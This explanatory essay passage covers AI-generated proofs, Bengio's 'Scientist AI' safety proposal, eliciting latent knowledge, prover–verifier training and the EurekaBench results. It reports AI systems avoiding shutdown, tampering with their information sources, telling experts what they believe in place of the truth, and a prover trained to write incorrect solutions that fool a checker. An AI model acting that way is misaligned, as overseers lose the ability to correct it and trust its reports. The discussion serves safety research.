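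Efforts to make the Riemann proof easier to understand began within days. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Lean makes this editing safe because the team can cut a passage and immediately check whether the proof still holds. Most of the original lines evidently had nothing to do with why the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge had already admitted that the code was "full of garbage".

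The shortened proof is still code, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of it in ordinary mathematical language with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. As with the Unique Games proof, a specialist is relying on AI systems to understand what an AI system produced, but here he can also check the finished argument against Lean.

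People are further from understanding the other two proofs. By late September, other researchers had written two papers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction, but both took the construction as given and examined what it depends on. Neither checked the proof. For Yang–Mills, outsiders had only the million lines of code to work from in mid-November.

Shortening a proof may not be enough to explain it. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem that cut the list of configurations to 633, but the proof still needed a computer.

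## Scientist AI: a proposal for a system that answers and explains

With the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs, people received a certified answer and then had to look for the explanation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would start with the explanation. It would form theories that explain its data, then use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each possible answer.

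The proposal is mainly about safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and his co-authors fear that capable agents will adopt goals nobody gave them, such as avoiding being switched off, and that people will lose control of them. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no preferences, and it could only report probabilities. On this account, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a network trained only to estimate whether a scan shows a tumour does not. The network would acquire a preference if its developers counted each missed tumour as two errors.

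### Averaging over theories

A Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories, which are statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language, and gives each one a weight:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

Each extra bit needed to state a theory T halves its weight, so short theories start with an advantage. P(data | T) is how probable the observed data would be if T were true. The inference machine then answers a question X by averaging what the theories predict:

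P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Here Y is a possible answer, and P(T | data) is the weight of theory T, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a compound stops bacteria growing, and there are two theories about how. Theory A is that it damages the cell membrane, and theory B is that it blocks an enzyme that only growing cells need. B takes two more bits to state, so A starts with four times its weight. But the data are six times as probable under B. The weights are therefore in the ratio 4 to 6, which gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Someone now asks whether the compound will kill bacteria that are not growing. The probability is 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so the answer is

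0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

A system that used only the better-supported theory would output 0.1. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence dangerous, especially in predicting whether an action will cause harm. They say that ordinary training encourages it, because a network that relies on only one of several equally good explanations scores as well as a network that allows for them all.

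No system could list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. It can train on cases that the world model generates, much as AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. More computation should therefore bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, even without more data from the world. However, when Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

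Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would judge other models and block them if necessary. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. The Canadian and German governments have also promised C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The same article describes the system as one LawZero is still creating, so the case that Scientist AI could make discoveries rests on its design.

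### Could it discover anything?

One way a Scientist AI could in principle discover things is by working out consequences of known theories that nobody had been able to calculate. Bengio and colleagues point out that the laws of physics take few bits to state, but predicting a molecule's behaviour from them takes an enormous amount of computing. An inference machine that approximated such calculations well could give its operators answers they could not have reached themselves, even if people had supplied every theory it used.

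It could also generate a new theory, which is harder. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can guess from the terrain where to look next, but can never be sure of having found every peak. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories so that it at least considers those, but this does not guarantee that it will find a better one. In the example of the compound, the correct theory may be a third one, C, that the system never generated. The answer of 0.42 would then be an average over two wrong theories, and operators could not tell this from the number.

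*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio never defines how much of the world the model should cover, and suggests that a model of the physical world could start with a strong presumption in favour of known laws. This would prevent many silly answers, but the system would also need more evidence to accept a revolutionary theory. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a five-fold symmetry that was impossible for a crystal under established theory. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation, but a Bayesian system would not have to. If it started with odds of a million to one against a new theory, six independent results that were each ten times as probable under that theory would bring the odds to even. But this would work only if the system's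 hypotheses already included crystals whose pattern never exactly repeats, the idea that resolved Shechtman's anomaly.

### Choosing experiments by what they would teach

A Scientist AI would propose experiments by expected information gain, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

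H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. One possible experiment is to expose bacteria that are not growing to the compound:

| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of theory A afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacteria die | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.59 bits |
| The bacteria survive | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.36 bits |

On average 0.46 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the expected gain is about 0.51 bits. A test would have an expected gain of zero if both theories predicted the same chance of growing bacteria dying. The score does not depend on which theory is right, so the system can recommend an experiment without preferring either result.

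Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments, making it more likely to choose those expected to yield more information. It would learn from simulations, each pairing an experiment with a theory and generating a result that fits the theory. People would run the real experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

But information gain does not measure importance. An experiment that settles a trivial question can yield as many bits as one that settles a profound question, so people would still have to choose which theories to tell apart.

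### Does choosing bring agency back?

Scientist AI would make some of the choices that Gwern counted as agency, since it would choose experiments and, during training, could concentrate on cases where its approximations were poor. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the worry that a system selected for choosing well will start to influence the world to score better. A system that maximised its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable, and a forecast about an election can change the result. A system that chose experiments could also try to tamper with its sources of information.

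The proposal's main safeguard is to keep the training objective separate from real events. Training adjusts the network to fit a fixed set of data, and an answer's score does not depend on what happens after it is given. Every consistent question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose among equally good answers according to their effects. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. To rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, and a second copy of the system could check whether releasing the answer would do harm. For experiments, the developers would exclude tampering from the allowed options and treat the system's own computations as outside the world it was reasoning about. A theory with a hidden goal would also be longer than one without it, and ten extra bits would divide its initial weight by 1,024.

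These measures address the incentives that training creates better than they address the research cycle. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. A laboratory that ran every experiment the system proposed and returned every result would come close to doing this.

Such a laboratory would still differ from an open-ended agent because the cycle would aim only at telling theories apart, which is a bounded task in Drexler's sense, and because a person could refuse any experiment. The power to refuse is a safeguard only if people keep judging the proposals, and Dennett would have expected them to do this less as the system proved more reliable. The guarantee of one correct answer also applies only to perfect training, and a real network with finite computing power would only approximate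 that answer. Bengio and colleagues propose confidence intervals and extra checks to deal with the errors, and they say that emergent agency needs more research.

### Getting the system to report what it has learned

A Scientist AI would give a summary explanation with each answer, and users could ask for a deeper justification of any part. Bengio and colleagues expect its theories to be readable because the system would favour short ones built from simple causes. They are less optimistic about individual answers, because the inference machine would often make predictions whose basis is hard to put into words, much as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water may still predict a splash by intuition. If no compact theory fitted the data, the world model might specify a trained predictor as its "theory". Protein folding might well be such a case, since the rule that a protein folds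 into its lowest-energy shape is short but has not given biologists a short reason for each shape.

Even a readable explanation may not report what the system has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a laboratory rewards a system when experts approve of its answers. From a subtle pattern in the measurements, the system has learned to represent an instrument fault that makes a useless drug look effective. The experts don't know about the fault, so they would approve of the answer "the drug works". The system could have learned to report what its internal model implies, or to predict what experts will believe. Both earn the same approval whenever the experts are right, but predicting their beliefs earns more in this case because the experts are wrong.

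The problem is worse when the experts have no concept for what the system has detected. A true answer may then sound like nonsense to them, and a familiar but wrong one will seem clearer, so training on approval will reward the wrong one.

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The training text establishes only that someone wrote X. The system would treat the truth of X as one possible hidden cause of the writing, alongside others such as the writer's motives, and users could ask for the probability of X itself. This should help when people lie or disagree, but it is less clear that it would help with discoveries. When experts agree, "experts believe X" explains their writing about as well as "X is true", and the two differ on exactly the questions that experts have wrong or have never considered. Experimental data can distinguish between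 them because a measurement does not depend on what anybody believes. A Scientist AI would therefore probably be more trustworthy in chemistry than in a field where most of its evidence was text.

A true answer would also have to make sense to people who lacked the concept it relied on. The system might need to teach them that concept by example, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.

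In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way of training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school-level maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its deceptive role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the deceptive solutions. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. Training only for correct answers produced a model that solved problems more accurately, but its solutions were harder to check.

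The experiment suggests that developers can make solutions easier to check, though with a tradeoff. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers, so for discoveries, the training would have to carry over from problems people can already solve. The training also rewarded solutions for being easy to check, not for explaining why the result holds.

### Asking for insight as well as a solution

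*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current AI agents can find explanations that teach people something. Its 26 tasks, prepared with ten scientists, come from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each starts with observations that experts found puzzling. In one, different models of the same planned fusion reactor predict different power outputs, and the agent has to find out why.

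Each agent had up to four hours and 1,000 steps to run experiments, mostly in simulators. It then submitted a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. Two AI judges checked that the mechanism respected basic constraints of the field. The program's predictions were scored on new data, and the judges decided how many of 306 insight questions the mechanisms could answer. The questions for a task on Antarctic ice shelves include why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

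| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions | Tasks that failed the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
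| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own mechanisms but gave much less insight. (On average, no agent surpassed the scientists at prediction, although the abstract says that agents do.) All the agents were free to choose their experiments, so the shortfall does not come from being limited to answering questions.

Experts who read the logs found that agents often stopped once their model fitted the data. In a task about how worms forage, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the model gave the right response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In the fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be an artefact of the simulation but did not run the test that would have settled the question. Choosing experiments by information gain is meant to prevent such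 omissions, if the possible artefact is among the theories being considered.

The comparison favours the scientists in some ways. The human mechanisms come from published research, which took far longer than four hours, and so do some of the insight questions. An agent that discovered something the experts had not thought of would get no credit for it. But the AI judges were sometimes too generous. A fusion expert thought Fable 5.1's work was the best of the submissions they had reviewed, but closer to the level of a master's student than a researcher.

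Much of the insight also emerged only when the judges ran further experiments with a submitted mechanism, as the main scoring allowed. When Geng and colleagues took the simulator away, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Its mechanisms apparently contained a good deal that the agent had not extracted. The same was true of the model that predicted the ranks of elliptic curves until people averaged the data.

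Better questions helped as well. On a neuroscience task, giving Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance raised the insight part of its score by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a general instruction to find a mechanism useful for future work. On the fusion task, the gains were 15.8 and 7.9 points respectively. This is encouraging for systems that only answer questions, but it covers one model and two tasks. Scientists studying a new phenomenon also do not yet know which questions its explanation will answer.

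Bisht and colleagues argue that more computing power and better tools will not be enough to make present AI scientists autonomous in the natural sciences. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds. A new battery material, by contrast, may take months to make, and the result then needs interpreting. They accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist" that leaves people at least part of the work, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results.

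Some of their reasons would also apply to a Scientist AI. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and the practical knowledge that experienced researchers never write down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis chose conditions better than experienced chemists did. A Scientist AI could learn that journals mostly publish successes, but it could not recover the missing results.

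They also argue that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus, and they found that 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in two fields of science. Scientist AI might do better here, because training its world model to cover every plausible theory is meant to have the opposite effect.

Bisht and colleagues also want an AI scientist to maintain both its beliefs and its changing objectives throughout an investigation. A Scientist AI would represent its beliefs as weights on its theories and update those weights as people add data. Its designers deliberately leave out the changing objectives, so its users would have to notice when an investigation needed a different question.
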